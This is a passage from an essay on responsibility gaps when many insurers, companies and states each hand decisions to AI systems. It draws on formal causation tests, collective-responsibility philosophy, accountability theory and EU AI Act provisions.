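In DDDD, the fourth insurer cannot stop the handover by holding, but it can avoid being a cause of it. Three delegations are enough to close the college, but two are not. The first two insurers' delegations are therefore sufficient only when the fourth insurer's is added, which makes the fourth insurer's delegation a cause by the NESS test. A hold could never have been a cause of the handover. The same reasoning applies to each of the other insurers, so all four delegations are causes, although any one insurer could have held without changing the result.

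The counterfactual test therefore identifies who controlled the outcome, and Braham and van Hees's test identifies who could have avoided taking part in it. Someone deciding where a region needs a safeguard has to know who could have stopped the handover, and in DDDD no one could. Someone judging the insurers afterward will probably prefer Braham and van Hees's test, because it seems wrong for the companies to bear less responsibility when all four delegate than the last three would if the first refused.

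But participation is a very inclusive standard. Suppose the insurers choose without seeing one another, and each thinks that every other insurer will delegate with probability *p*, independently. An insurer's delegation will be a cause of the handover if at least two of the other three delegate, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This is one half if *p* is one half, and just under 3 percent if *p* is 0.1. Holding is never a cause of the handover, so an insurer that delegates at either value of *p*, and finds that the college has closed, is responsible. Even if 10,000 companies delegate where 3,000 would have been enough, all 10,000 are causes, because each belongs to some set of exactly 3,000.

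If *p* is zero, nobody is responsible. An insurer that was justifiably certain the others would not automate could not lower a risk it believed was zero. All four insurers could reason this way and together close the college. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void. They once argued that such cases were too peculiar to worry about in committees, but they now concede that this argument is unconvincing in other settings, and the handover is far from a committee decision. By 2026 few insurers could justifiably be certain that their competitors would never automate, but one that automated much earlier may have had a better case.

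*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) argues that Braham and van Hees use too simple a version of the NESS test, because it can miss an act that produces an outcome through an intermediate event. If the first insurer's success persuades the college to cut its budget, and the cut closes the college, the insurer's act surely matters even if it was not part of the final set of conditions. The fuller NESS test traces causes through such chains but, according to the paper, gives wrong answers in other cases. The paper's own version also requires that some alternative act would not have caused the outcome by the same route.

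*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* raises a more basic objection, that nobody has properly defined "sufficient". The example of the four insurers specifies that three delegations close the college, but for a claim such as "people have lost effective control of the economy", no one can say which set of steps would be enough.

### A fifth party

The gap in responsibility closes if a fifth party acts last, sees all four choices and can refuse the overall handover. If three or more insurers delegate, the handover goes through only if the fifth party accepts it. The fifth party is then responsible whenever the handover happens, because refusing would have prevented it. In DDDD and DDDH, where no one was responsible before, the fifth party alone is responsible.

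Responsibility can still be spread across several parties. In HDDD, the second, third and fourth insurers could still have saved the college, so four parties are now responsible instead of three. Three are responsible in DHDD and two in DDHD. An insurer might also take less care because it expects someone else to look at the total. The claims director reasoned in much the same way when she relied on the handler.

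Whether this is a defect depends on what we want from responsibility. Mohsen and Naumov treat having several responsible parties as a safeguard, which they call peer oversight. A procedure has *k*-oversight if at least *k* parties are responsible for every harmful outcome, meaning that each had a chance to prevent it. With two responsible parties, a single mistake is no longer enough to let the harm through, because both have to fail. The fifth party provides only one-oversight, since it alone is responsible in DDDD. A sixth party with its own power to refuse would provide two-oversight.

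I think both sides are right about different moments. It is better to have two parties who can stop the handover before it happens, but an investigator would rather deal with one afterward. If we have to choose, diffusion is better than a gap, because an investigator can question two parties who blame each other but has nobody to question in a gap.

Mohsen and Naumov also show that merging parties can close a gap. In their example, three factories, one after another, each put a load of pollution into one of two lakes, and the fish die if either lake receives two loads. Merging the second and third factories closes the gap, but merging the first and second does not. Merging any two of the insurers closes the gap, because the merged company can hold twice and save the college whatever the others do, so it is responsible whenever the college closes. But reducing four insurers to three also gives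 one of them more power over everyone's claims, which works against the aim of protecting people from a transfer of power.

### What closing every gap requires

Under fairly broad assumptions, the only way to avoid a responsibility gap is to give one party a lot of power. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures that end in Yes or No. They call a party a dictator at some point in the procedure if, from there on, it can force either answer whatever the others do. An *elected dictatorship* is a procedure in which someone becomes a dictator at some point, however events unfold. They prove that, when everyone knows the earlier moves, a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

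One half of this holds because someone who could have forced either answer could have prevented the one that occurred. For the other half, suppose that in some course of events nobody is ever a dictator, and that the first person able to force an answer can force No but not Yes. If she forces No, the others can act so that she never gains the power to force Yes, and the procedure ends in No. Nobody could have forced Yes before she gained her power, because nobody could force anything. Nobody else could have forced Yes afterward, because she was forcing No. The procedure therefore has a gap, since it can end in No with no one responsible.

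The fifth party closes the gap but cannot force a handover that two insurers have blocked. It is not a counterexample, because Naumov and Tao require someone to be responsible for either answer. If two insurers hold and the handover would have been a great benefit, nobody is responsible for losing it. The procedure for launching American Minuteman missiles has the same limitation. The president gives the order, and two officers must turn their keys together. Any of the three could prevent a launch, so all are responsible if one happens, but nobody is responsible for a failure to launch because none of them could have guaranteed a launch.

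So we can have someone responsible for every excessive handover without creating a dictator, as long as we accept that nobody might be responsible for excessive caution. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the delay caused by excessive caution would be. For a medical AI that would save thousands of lives, a lack of responsibility for excessive caution matters as well as a lack of responsibility for excessive handover.

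A dictator in this sense can let others make the decision. Naumov and Tao imagine a dean who can either make an unpopular decision herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee an outcome, so none is responsible. The dean is responsible however they vote, because she could have settled the question herself. Someone with full authority over a set of decisions who passed them to AI systems would be responsible for the same reason. But no one has full authority over the overall handover.

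Avoiding diffusion of responsibility can require much the same concentration of power. When an American president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override him, responsibility is diffused, because both could have made the bill law and both are responsible for its failure. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that if parties take turns and see all earlier moves, any procedure free of such diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If there are only two parties, one must be a dictator from the start. The result does not cover simultaneous votes. A secret majority vote can avoid diffusion without a dictator, but it does so by leaving no voter responsible.

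Braham and van Hees reach a related conclusion with their own test. They consider procedures with at least three possible outcomes and ask who is responsible for the features of an outcome as well as for the outcome itself. Responsibility is fragmented in their example, where a hiring committee has to choose among Ben and Alice, who both study social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is tied and the chairman picks Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the committee hiring a social choice theorist but not for its hiring a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. The chairman is responsible for both.

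Braham and van Hees prove that any procedure that never produces gaps and never fragments responsibility has a dictator. They think we should accept fragmentation to avoid gaps without a dictator, although it makes people's responsibility harder to compare and lets those who want to avoid blame argue about which features matter.

The theorem covers any feature of an outcome, so the only gaps might concern something trivial, such as whether the successful candidate is bald. The authors leave open which features the proof needs. The theorem also guarantees only that a gap or fragmentation is possible, and a procedure may work for years without either. It allows for more than two outcomes, but Naumov and Tao's theorem about gaps does not. They give an example with the answers Yes, No and Maybe in which one party can prevent any particular answer but cannot force any, so there is neither a gap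 nor a dictator. A handover comes in degrees, so we should be careful about applying the two-answer result to it.

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) make a stronger claim about AI in particular. They argue that once the AI agents in a mixed group are autonomous enough, and people and agents influence one another in a loop, no way of holding individuals accountable can meet four conditions at once. Two of these conditions are that nobody's responsibility exceeds what they could predict and that the individual shares add up to the whole. These two already conflict for the insurer's two checkers, neither of whom is an AI, because between them they could foresee a rise of 32 points and the actual rise was 96. Someone who thinks part of a harm can be nobody's responsibility will reject the second condition. The theorem also depends on a particular mathematical model of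 how AI agents choose their actions, so it is weak evidence about real organizations.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

If nobody is responsible for an outcome, someone may still be responsible for that fact. When a paper submitted to a conference goes unreviewed, the person assigned to review it is responsible. If nobody was assigned, the chair is responsible for leaving it without a reviewer. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use this example to introduce second-order responsibility, which they define as counterfactual responsibility for the gap. A party has it if

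1. the bad outcome happened and no one is counterfactually responsible for it, and
2. given what the earlier parties did, this party had an action that would have guaranteed, whatever the later parties did, that this combination did not arise.

In symbols, let *G* stand for "the bad outcome happened and no one is counterfactually responsible for it", and let *v*ᵢ be the action of party *i*. Party *i* is second-order responsible if

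*G* ∧ ∃*v*ᵢ ∀*v*ᵢ₊₁ … ∀*v*ₙ ¬*G*

where the second part means that *i* had some action that avoids *G* for all possible actions of the parties after it.

In the insurers' case, the gap consists of DDDD and DDDH, the two sequences in which the first three insurers delegate. Any of them could have avoided the gap by holding. If the college had still closed, at least one later insurer would have been counterfactually responsible. So the first three are all second-order responsible, but the fourth is not, because the gap was already unavoidable when its turn came.

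If no one is responsible for the gap, someone may be responsible for this second gap, and so on through higher orders. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* parties each act once, someone is responsible at order *n* or lower, unless the outcome was unavoidable from the start. Shi's *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) had already shown, in a more general setting, that higher-order responsibility closes the gaps left by counterfactual and seeing-to-it responsibility.

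This is only a partial solution because it changes what the parties are responsible for. The first insurer can fairly be asked why it made it harder to hold anyone responsible for the college's closure, but that is different from being asked why it closed the college. Jiang and Naumov present higher-order responsibility as a way to avoid diffusion of responsibility and single out individuals. It does so in their own example, but here it picks out three of the four insurers. It also covers only moves made under a given rule. Whoever set up a region in which no one oversees the college's survival may not have been a party, yet could bear more responsibility for that gap than any insurer.

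### Finding gaps in advance

Checking the sixteen sequences by hand took a few minutes. With 30 insurers there would be more than a billion sequences. Jiang and Naumov examine how hard it is, in general, to check whether a procedure has a gap or allows diffusion when its rule is written as a short logical formula.

To rule out a gap, we have to show that for *every* sequence that ends badly, *some* party had an action that would have prevented the outcome under *every* later choice. This claim alternates between "every" and "some" in three layers, so computer scientists call it a Π3 problem. Jiang and Naumov prove that it is Π3-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of that form. To rule out diffusion, we have to show that for *every* bad sequence and *every* pair of actions by which two parties might have prevented it, *some* later choices would have defeated at least one of those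 actions. This claim has only two layers, and checking it is Π2-complete. Jiang and Naumov were surprised to find that checking for both problems at once is also only Π2-complete, which makes it easier in this sense than checking for gaps alone.

No known shortcut works reliably for the hardest rules, so a regulator could not expect a program to find every gap in a complicated set of approval rules. But these results concern the worst case. If the rule is simply that a handover happens once enough parties delegate, a gap is easy to spot. When all the parties delegate, no one is counterfactually responsible if the handover would still have happened had any single party refused. If the handover needed every party, they are all responsible.

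### What the models leave out

All these results depend on the insurers knowing the rule. As *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) observes, Braham and van Hees allow people to be uncertain about what others will do but not about what will follow from everyone's actions. Suppose nobody knows whether it takes three delegations to close the college or four. Each of the four insurers in DDDD could have saved it alone if it takes four, but none could have if it takes three. The counterfactual test then holds either all of them or none of them responsible, depending on a threshold that none of them knew.

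Naumov and Tao avoid this for procedures with hidden information by holding a party responsible only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. A man who draws the long straw is not responsible for it if he couldn't tell which straw was which. But by that standard none of the insurers is responsible, even if it takes four delegations, because none knew that holding would work. The gap grows as people know less about where the dangerous thresholds are, and they know very little about the thresholds for the overall handover.

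The models also need a complete list of parties. An insurer can't work out what its choice will do if it doesn't know whether it is the fourth party to delegate or the fortieth. New companies keep appearing, and those that have already delegated can delegate more. There is no last move, so a fifth party could not wait for a final total before deciding whether to accept it. It would have to keep checking the total and refuse while it was still growing.

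A committee or a legislature has a decision procedure before anyone analyzes it, but nobody agreed that three delegations should close the college. That rule follows from the college's finances, and the analyst chose which parties to include. Braham and van Hees acknowledge that this choice is not neutral. If I promise to water your plant and forget, and the plant dies, we naturally consider only the two of us, though the Queen of England did not water it either. Leaving out the college may be harder to defend than leaving out the Queen. If the college had enough savings to train assessors for a single insurer, and could have found places for them all, it could have stayed open whatever the insurers did. It would then have been the fifth party, and there would have been no gap in responsibility.

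## Whether a group is responsible, and whether a remaining gap matters

In those models, each insurer is a separate candidate for responsibility. If none of the four is responsible for closing the college, perhaps they are responsible as a group. The same might be true of everyone who contributes to the overall handover, but that depends on what kind of group they form.

### Three kinds of collective

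Van de Poel and his co-authors divide collectives into three kinds, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* describes:

- an *organized group*, such as a company or a committee;
- people engaged in *joint action*, such as two friends carrying a sofa downstairs, who share an aim that neither could achieve alone;
- an *occasional collection*, whose members have no common aim, but whom we can reasonably expect to organize or act together to prevent harm or do good.

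The insurer is an organized group, and its claims director and handler act jointly when they settle claims. The developer, the insurer, the regulator and everyone else who hands decisions to AI have no common aim, so they are an occasional collection at most. The book's case study of such a collection, about a manure processing facility in the Netherlands, has similarly varied members: individual farmers, agricultural organizations, the Ministry of Agriculture and the European Community.

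Collins, in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, has a similar classification, but her loosest category, the diffuse collective, is broader. It covers any set of agents who neither respond to one another in pursuit of a common goal nor decide through a common procedure. Her examples include "humanity", "tech companies" and "me, BP, and Botswana". An occasional collection is a diffuse collective that we can reasonably expect to do something together. Nobody expects that of Collins, BP and Botswana, and we would need an argument to show that we can reasonably expect it of the parties to the handover.

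### What makes a group a responsible agent

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very poor safety standards, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List (2019) uses this case in *Group Responsibility* to introduce the view that an organized group can itself be responsible, over and above its members.

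List developed his account with the philosopher Philip Pettit. A group is an agent if it has beliefs about how things are, has goals, and acts on its beliefs in pursuit of its goals. This is a low bar, since even a thermostat arguably meets it. To be responsible for a choice, a group must also meet three conditions:

1. it can judge its options as right or wrong, and act on those judgments (moral agency);
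2. it has the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to that information;
3. it has the freedom and control that the choice requires.

A company can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject, which is a reason to think the judgment belongs to the company. List's example is a court with three judges, but the same can happen with three company directors. Suppose their company's policy is to automate claims if and only if the AI agent is accurate, customers can appeal and the change saves money. Each director thinks exactly one of these conditions is false, and each picks a different one. When they vote on each condition separately, all three pass by two votes to one, so the company automates, although every director thinks it shouldn't.

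An individualist can reply that the directors accepted this way of voting, and that any of them could have pointed out the result before it took effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* reports two broader objections, that groups cannot be moral agents at all and that blaming groups is unfair to individuals. List agrees that individuals can be responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, authorizing them or designing its procedures, and he counts regulators among those who may authorize them. He argues only that these individual shares don't always add up to the group's responsibility.

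List also rejects the argument that some group must be responsible because otherwise nobody would be. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre where people get hurt even though the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. The pedestrians are too loosely connected to be responsible as a group, and we have to accept that no one is responsible. The same could be true of the overall handover, so each candidate has to pass the test on its own merits.

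### Five candidates

| Candidate | Can it make moral judgments and act on them? | Can it find out about the overall handover? | Can it refuse the overall handover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI company | Yes, if its procedures allow moral reasons to count | Partly, from its own customers | No, only its own part |
| The AI industry | No, it has no common procedure | Partly, if companies shared their figures | Not unless it organizes |
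| A state | Yes | Yes, within its borders | Largely, within its borders |
| Several states together | Only through a body that decides for them | Yes, within their borders | Only as far as they give that body the power |
| Humanity | No | No | No |

An AI company can be responsible for what it builds and sells, but it doesn't know which checks its customers have dropped, and it can't stop them from buying from a competitor. Collins argues that we can't hold a group morally responsible if its procedures give its members no way to raise moral reasons. This moral agency condition creates an awkward incentive, because a company might escape responsibility by making sure that nobody can raise them. List suggests that powerful organizations should have to show that they have suitable procedures before they get a licence to operate. Even without such a rule, we could blame the people who designed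 the company that way.

The leaders of the big AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace, so they may share an aim, but sharing an aim does not give them a procedure for making decisions as a group.

A state is the strongest candidate for a responsible group. It has procedures for making moral judgments, even if it uses them badly, and List's information condition requires only reasonable access to the relevant information. The claims director couldn't find out which checks other insurers had dropped, but a legislature can order every insurer to report them, so a state that never asks has a poor excuse for not knowing. It would be responsible for failing to investigate and intervene, even though it didn't decide on the handover. Pressure from rival states might reduce its responsibility for failing to intervene, but not for failing to investigate.

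Several states become an agent only if they set up a body that decides for them. Even then, the body can give its members only the tasks they have allowed it to give, as Collins points out about intergovernmental organizations. If an international AI agency could collect figures but not set limits, it might learn about the handover without being able to control it.

Humanity fails all three conditions, although in one sense it may have caused the handover. Collins borrows the example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If the pigeon pecks at a crimson target, the cause is that the target is red, because the pigeon would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, the college closes because enough insurers delegate, whichever ones they are. On this view, a diffuse collective can cause an outcome even when no member does.

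*From Individual to Collective Responsibility* argues that because no one can do anything about global warming alone, there is a strong initial case for holding all of us morally responsible together. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* raises the possibility that a whole society is the responsible agent. For example, if an AI system picks up a bias from the English language, generations of English speakers helped create that bias. But they never decided anything together, and many died before anyone built a computer, so it is hard to see what they could have done differently as a group.

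### Failing to organize

Perhaps a group can be responsible for not having become an agent. *Being implicated* describes an earthquake in which a falling beam pins a man to the floor. Three people pass separately, unaware of one another. Each hears him cry for help and walks on because the site looks dirty and the weather is unpleasant. Any two of them could have saved him, but one alone could not. It seems fitting to be indignant at all three over his death, although we can't say that he died because of any one person's indifference. The four insurers have a similar structure, since at least two of them have to hold to keep the college open.

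The philosopher Virginia Held devised the original cases of this type. In 1970 she argued that a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act together when any reasonable person would see what they should do. If the right action isn't obvious, they can still be responsible for failing to organize themselves to decide.

In a passage that List quotes, Held says that an organized group's responsibility doesn't automatically pass to its members, because the group also includes a method of deciding. A random collection is nothing more than its members, so if it is responsible, each of them seems to be responsible too. If Held is right, then, a random collection can never face the problem of many hands in van de Poel's strict sense, which requires that no individual be responsible. Either the developer, the insurer, the regulator and the handler would each be responsible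 for not organizing, or they would have no collective responsibility.

*Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (Petersson 2007) reviews the dispute that followed. Stanley Bates objected that the people in Held's examples discuss what to do, so they already have an informal way of deciding. Torbjörn Tännsjö was more permissive than Held. He would treat any set of people as a collective agent, and he compared its responsibility to strict liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for damage without being at fault. Petersson replies that strict liability is designed to compensate victims and prevent harm regardless of guilt, so it can't show that anyone deserves blame. Tännsjö's view also has no natural limit, because if two people could have lifted a girder off a victim, it implies that every pair of people in the world failed to lift it.

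Petersson would count people as a collective agent if they see themselves as parts of a unit that acts, and if seeing themselves this way explains what they do. The insurer's staff probably meet this condition, but few of them see themselves as part of a unit with hospitals and banks.

Collins argues that diffuse collectives can't be morally responsible, because they have no decisions, intentions or attempts of their own. Even if most people wanted to limit the handover, that would be a fact about many individuals, not an intention of the collective. A diffuse collective can't have duties either, since it can't reason about whether to fulfil them. Its members can have duties, however, and Collins has argued elsewhere that when only an organized group could prevent a serious harm, individuals may each have a duty to take steps toward creating one. Assigning duties to individuals also avoids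 a puzzle that *On Individual and Shared Obligations* discusses, about how a group can have obligations before it has organized.

Collins's approach is fairer to someone who tries and fails. Suppose one passer-by had stopped and shouted for help, but nobody came. If the random collection is responsible and its responsibility passes to each member, this passer-by seems to share that responsibility, which can't be right. On Collins's approach, the passer-by has done her duty.

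An insurer could fulfil such a duty by publishing which checks it has dropped, or by promising to train assessors if one competitor does the same. The AI company employees who petitioned the US government in July 2026 were arguably fulfilling theirs. A company can comply with little effort by calling for coordination and changing nothing. A conditional promise is better evidence of good faith because the company has to keep it if someone accepts. The duty to organize is weaker and much less definite for the parties to the handover than for the passers-by, who needed only one other person and could see what to do. The parties to the handover number in the millions and disagree about whether it is harmful.

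### Competition and cooperation

The philosopher Hein Duijf defines a responsibility void as a case in which a group is morally responsible for an outcome but no member is. He argues that whether such voids can arise depends on how the parties ought to reason. In a competitive setting, each party should ask "What should I do?", whereas in a cooperative one, each should ask "What should we do?" and then do her part.

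He thinks that competitive settings contain no such voids, though their outcomes may be tragic. If the parties were right to reason as competitors, they were not a group that could be responsible, so this is not a case where a group is responsible but none of its members is. If they were wrong to do so, we can blame each party that reasoned that way.

Cooperation can leave a responsibility void when people make reasonable mistakes about one another. In Duijf's example, two football teammates must each choose left or right, with no time to talk. One passes left, the other runs right, and they miss the chance to score. Each can blame the other for guessing wrong, but neither guess was worse than the other.

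AI adoption includes both kinds of setting. The claims director and the handler worked for the same insurer and shared its aims. If each reasonably expected the other to keep checking, they were like the footballers. Different insurers are competitors, so Duijf's argument about competition appears to cover them. But if they were right to compete, his argument shows that the group isn't responsible for closing the college either, without identifying anyone who is. Someone who thinks responsibility is called for will still see a gap.

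Competitors can also face a cooperative problem. Suppose it costs an insurer $1 million a year to train assessors, and losing the college would eventually cost each of the four $3 million a year. The group does best if exactly two of them train assessors, and there are six possible pairs. If they can't communicate, and each reasonably expects two of the others to do it, nobody trains anyone and the college closes, even though all four were trying to do what was best for the group. An agreement would prevent this, and so would an obvious convention, such as leaving the training to the two largest. Whether insurers are right to act as pure competitors therefore depends partly on whether competition law lets them make such an agreement.

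### Whether AI creates a gap of its own

Nothing so far depends much on what an AI system is. Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, makes this into a general thesis, which also appears in the journal article *Uncovering the gap* (2025): every responsibility gap that AI seems to create is really a problem of many hands or a question about collective agency. The argument has two main premises. The first is that AI creates a gap only by breaking the link between responsibility and an agent's control. The second is that there are three views of what an AI system is:

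- *Neither a moral agent nor responsible.* Only people can be responsible, and the difficulty is how to divide responsibility among them.
- *A moral agent, but not responsible.* The difficulty is still how to divide responsibility among people.
- *A responsible moral agent.* We should then understand the system through the idea of a responsible collective.

According to Llorca Albareda, AI is distinctive because it gives people new things to be responsible for, such as large databases and the criteria they use in training, and because its effects are greater when so many systems operate in so many places.

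Someone who builds a learning robot alone at home is an obvious counterexample to the treatment of the first two views, because no one else is involved. A defender could answer that the builder relied on other people's components, data and methods. But that would make nearly every accident a problem of many hands, since even someone who buys a candle relies on other people's work.

The treatment of the third view is also open to doubt. List sees no conceptual reason why future robots couldn't meet his conditions for responsibility. A robot that met them might be responsible as an individual person is, without belonging to any collective. Resembling group agents in some ways wouldn't make AI systems collectives.

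These objections matter less for the overall handover, which involves many hands on any view of AI. If Llorca Albareda is right, people who study the handover can learn from work on climate change and oil spills without waiting for a theory of machine agency.

### Denying the gap and welcoming it

Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap to worry about. Danaher (2022) summarizes the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace responsibility for a machine's actions to people, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then nobody is, and demanding that someone be responsible is a mistake. On this view, a harmful handover that nobody could have foreseen would be like List's stampede.

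In a 2022 article, Peter Königs asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to specify when the gaps occur and, if they do, to explain why they should concern us. *Diffused responsibility*, which discusses AI systems that support clinical decisions, is less dismissive. It accepts that gaps can occur but attributes them to poor management of responsibility spread among many people, and denies that using AI makes them inevitable.

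Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps and argues that we should sometimes welcome them. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she has failed the other. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that nothing tragic happened, by making the choice and living with it, or by delegating it. Delegating it to another person only passes on the burden, but delegating it to a machine may relieve everyone of it, as long as we don't insist on finding a responsible person afterward.

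Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and he notes that some designs make the burden heavier. Engineers who must program a car for unavoidable crashes, for instance, have to make the tragic choice themselves, in advance. Another reason for caution is that the burden has a use, since a doctor who has to choose between patients will probably press harder for more equipment. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* recommends the opposite, that people voluntarily take on the responsibility a gap leaves unassigned.

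Danaher's argument can justify only a small part of the overall handover. Deciding whether a policy covers a burst pipe is usually not a tragic choice, because the question has a correct answer and the customer is entitled to it. The argument also supports only delegation that someone has considered and chosen, because the benefits of delegating have to outweigh the drawbacks. It therefore gives no reason to welcome a gap in responsibility for an overall handover that nobody compared with any alternative.

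### What responsibility is for

Tigard's argument is most persuasive if the point of responsibility is to blame people, but people also assign responsibility for other reasons. In *The Problem of Many Hands: Climate Change as an Example*, van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011) define a gap in the distribution of responsibility as a problem of many hands only if it is morally problematic, and they think this depends on why we are distributing responsibility. The same gap can therefore matter for one purpose and not for another.

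If we assign responsibility in order to blame those who deserve it, the gap may not matter. Neither the claims director nor the handler had reason to expect most of the rise in missed errors, and if nobody deserves blame for that part, blaming nobody is correct. The gap is a problem only if someone who deserves blame escapes it. The insurer may be one example, since it could have told the handler that the second check had ended, and a state that never asked what was happening may be another.

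Compensation doesn't require anyone to be at fault. A rule that makes insurers pay for their agents' mistakes would help a customer whose claim an agent wrongly refused, and so would a fund that all insurers pay into. It is harder to compensate for the overall handover. If a country loses most of its claims assessors, it is unclear who has suffered the loss or how much it is worth, and money may not restore their skills for many years.

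The gap matters more for prevention. If nobody has a duty to watch the total, probably nobody will, and showing that no one is to blame for past steps does nothing about future ones. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists a gap in "active responsibility" separately from gaps in culpability and in moral and public accountability. A sceptic can reply that closing the gap might do more harm than good, for instance if closer oversight delays a medical system that would save lives. That may be true of many individual steps. But nobody can know whether it is true of the whole handover unless someone weighs the overall harms and benefits, and nobody currently has that job.

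Blame can also help prevent harm. List mentions a "developmental rationale" for holding groups responsible. Roughly, we treat a group as responsible so that it becomes more capable of responsibility, as parents do with teenagers. Governments could treat the AI industry this way, although this would work better if the industry had a body that could respond.

Responsibility has a fourth purpose, democratic authorization. People who are subject to power should have a say in who holds it, directly or through representatives who answer to them. This kind of gap can exist even if no one is harmed, so the best test is a handover that goes well.

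### A handover that turns out well

Suppose in twenty years AI systems decide nearly all insurance claims and applications for loans and benefits. They are faster than people were and make fewer mistakes, and nobody is worse off. No person or body ever approved the change as a whole.

If the handover turns out well, there is no harm to blame anyone for and no loss to compensate. There may still be a gap in credit, because nobody deserves much praise for an outcome that nobody controlled. Danaher notes that the philosopher Sven Nyholm has drawn attention to positive gaps like this. A good result doesn't show that the parties took enough care. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still taken a serious risk, and the parties to the handover may have been just as lucky if nobody was tracking how much authority they had handed over in total.

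The lack of authorization is less obviously a problem in itself. Nobody authorized the dependence of American suburbs on cars, and few people think this alone makes it illegitimate. But a benefit office has power over people, because it can refuse someone an income and the state will enforce its decision. We expect citizens to control who holds such power, even if the holder uses it wisely. If a clerical error put an unelected stranger in charge of the benefit office, he would have no right to the job even if he did it very well.

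This argument applies less well to private companies. A customer who dislikes her insurer's AI agent can move to another insurer, so she has some say without a vote. She loses that say when every insurer uses an AI agent, particularly if the law requires her to have insurance.

Citizens could perhaps authorize the handover afterward, in a referendum. If the country still has enough people who can assess claims and benefit applications, voters can choose between keeping the AI systems and going back, and a large majority for keeping them would answer most of the complaint. But if those people have retired and nobody has replaced them, going back might stop benefit payments for years. Voters would then be like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, who accepts a proposal because rejecting it would leave her with nothing. A meaningful vote would have to take place while the country still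 had enough staff to go back.

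## What existing accountability rules cover

Voters would be better prepared for that choice if someone had to explain the handover while it was happening. Existing law already requires many explanations about AI, and this section examines whether any of those requirements cover the overall handover.

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability by four parts in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An *actor* has to explain its *conduct* to a *forum*, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can question and judge the actor, which may face *consequences*.

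The definition is deliberately narrow. A company that posts information on its website is transparent, but it isn't accountable unless a specific body can question it about what it posted. Consulting people before a decision doesn't count either, because accountability in this sense concerns what someone has already done. The consequences can be informal, such as having to answer in front of television cameras. A body other than the one asking questions may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament presses the minister.

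### What is missing for the overall handover

Finding the responsible actor is hard even inside one organization, whose conduct often results, Bovens writes, from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum, such as a court, can question the organization as a whole, its head, any one member on behalf of all, or each member about their own contribution. Questioning the organization or its head requires a common organization or head, which the parties to the overall handover lack. Questioning one member on behalf of all would let a court ask a claims handler to justify what hospitals did, and Bovens thinks this approach suits only small bodies such as cabinets. Questioning each party about its own contribution is possible and fair, but each would explain only its own step in the handover.

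There is also no conduct to account for, because nobody carried out the overall handover. The closest thing to such conduct is a state's failure to find out how large the handover had become, and an accountability forum can ask about an omission.

Many bodies already hold organizations to account. An insurer answers to its regulator for treating customers fairly, to the courts for honoring its contracts, and to its shareholders for making money. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, because each body wants different information and applies different standards. Each also looks at a different part of the handover of authority to AI, and only a legislature can ask about any subject it chooses.

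A legislature can also get answers about part of the overall handover. Where ministers answer to parliament, a committee can ask the minister in charge of benefits how many applications AI systems decided last year, and how many of those a person read. The minister is the actor, running the benefit office is the conduct, and the minister can be removed from the job. All four parts of accountability are therefore in place for the government's own share of the handover, whether or not anyone uses them. Nobody holds a comparable position for insurers, banks and private clinics taken together.

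Consequences depend on the other parts of accountability. A forum can punish a step that breaks a rule, but it has nothing to punish if every step was lawful. A legislature could still change the law, but Bovens would call that control, a broader category that includes accountability, orders and financial incentives.

The word "accountability" goes back to a count of property that William I of England ordered in 1085. Property holders had to report what they possessed, and royal agents listed it all in the Domesday Books so that the king knew what was in his realm. No government has a similar list of the decisions AI systems make in its territory.

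### European law

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the *provider* of an AI system, roughly the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, and on the *deployer*, the organization that uses it. Under *Article 25* (European Commission, consolidated text of July 27, 2026), another party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

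If a benefit office buys a general-purpose assistant and uses it to decide applications, the office becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company that made the assistant must then give the office technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and allow it access for testing. These duties don't apply if the company clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The office also needs a written agreement with whoever supplies the models and tools inside the system, so that it can get the information it needs to comply.

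The Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, spelled out these duties of cooperation and made breaches punishable by fines, but it also postponed the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and August 2, 2028, for those covered by product safety law.

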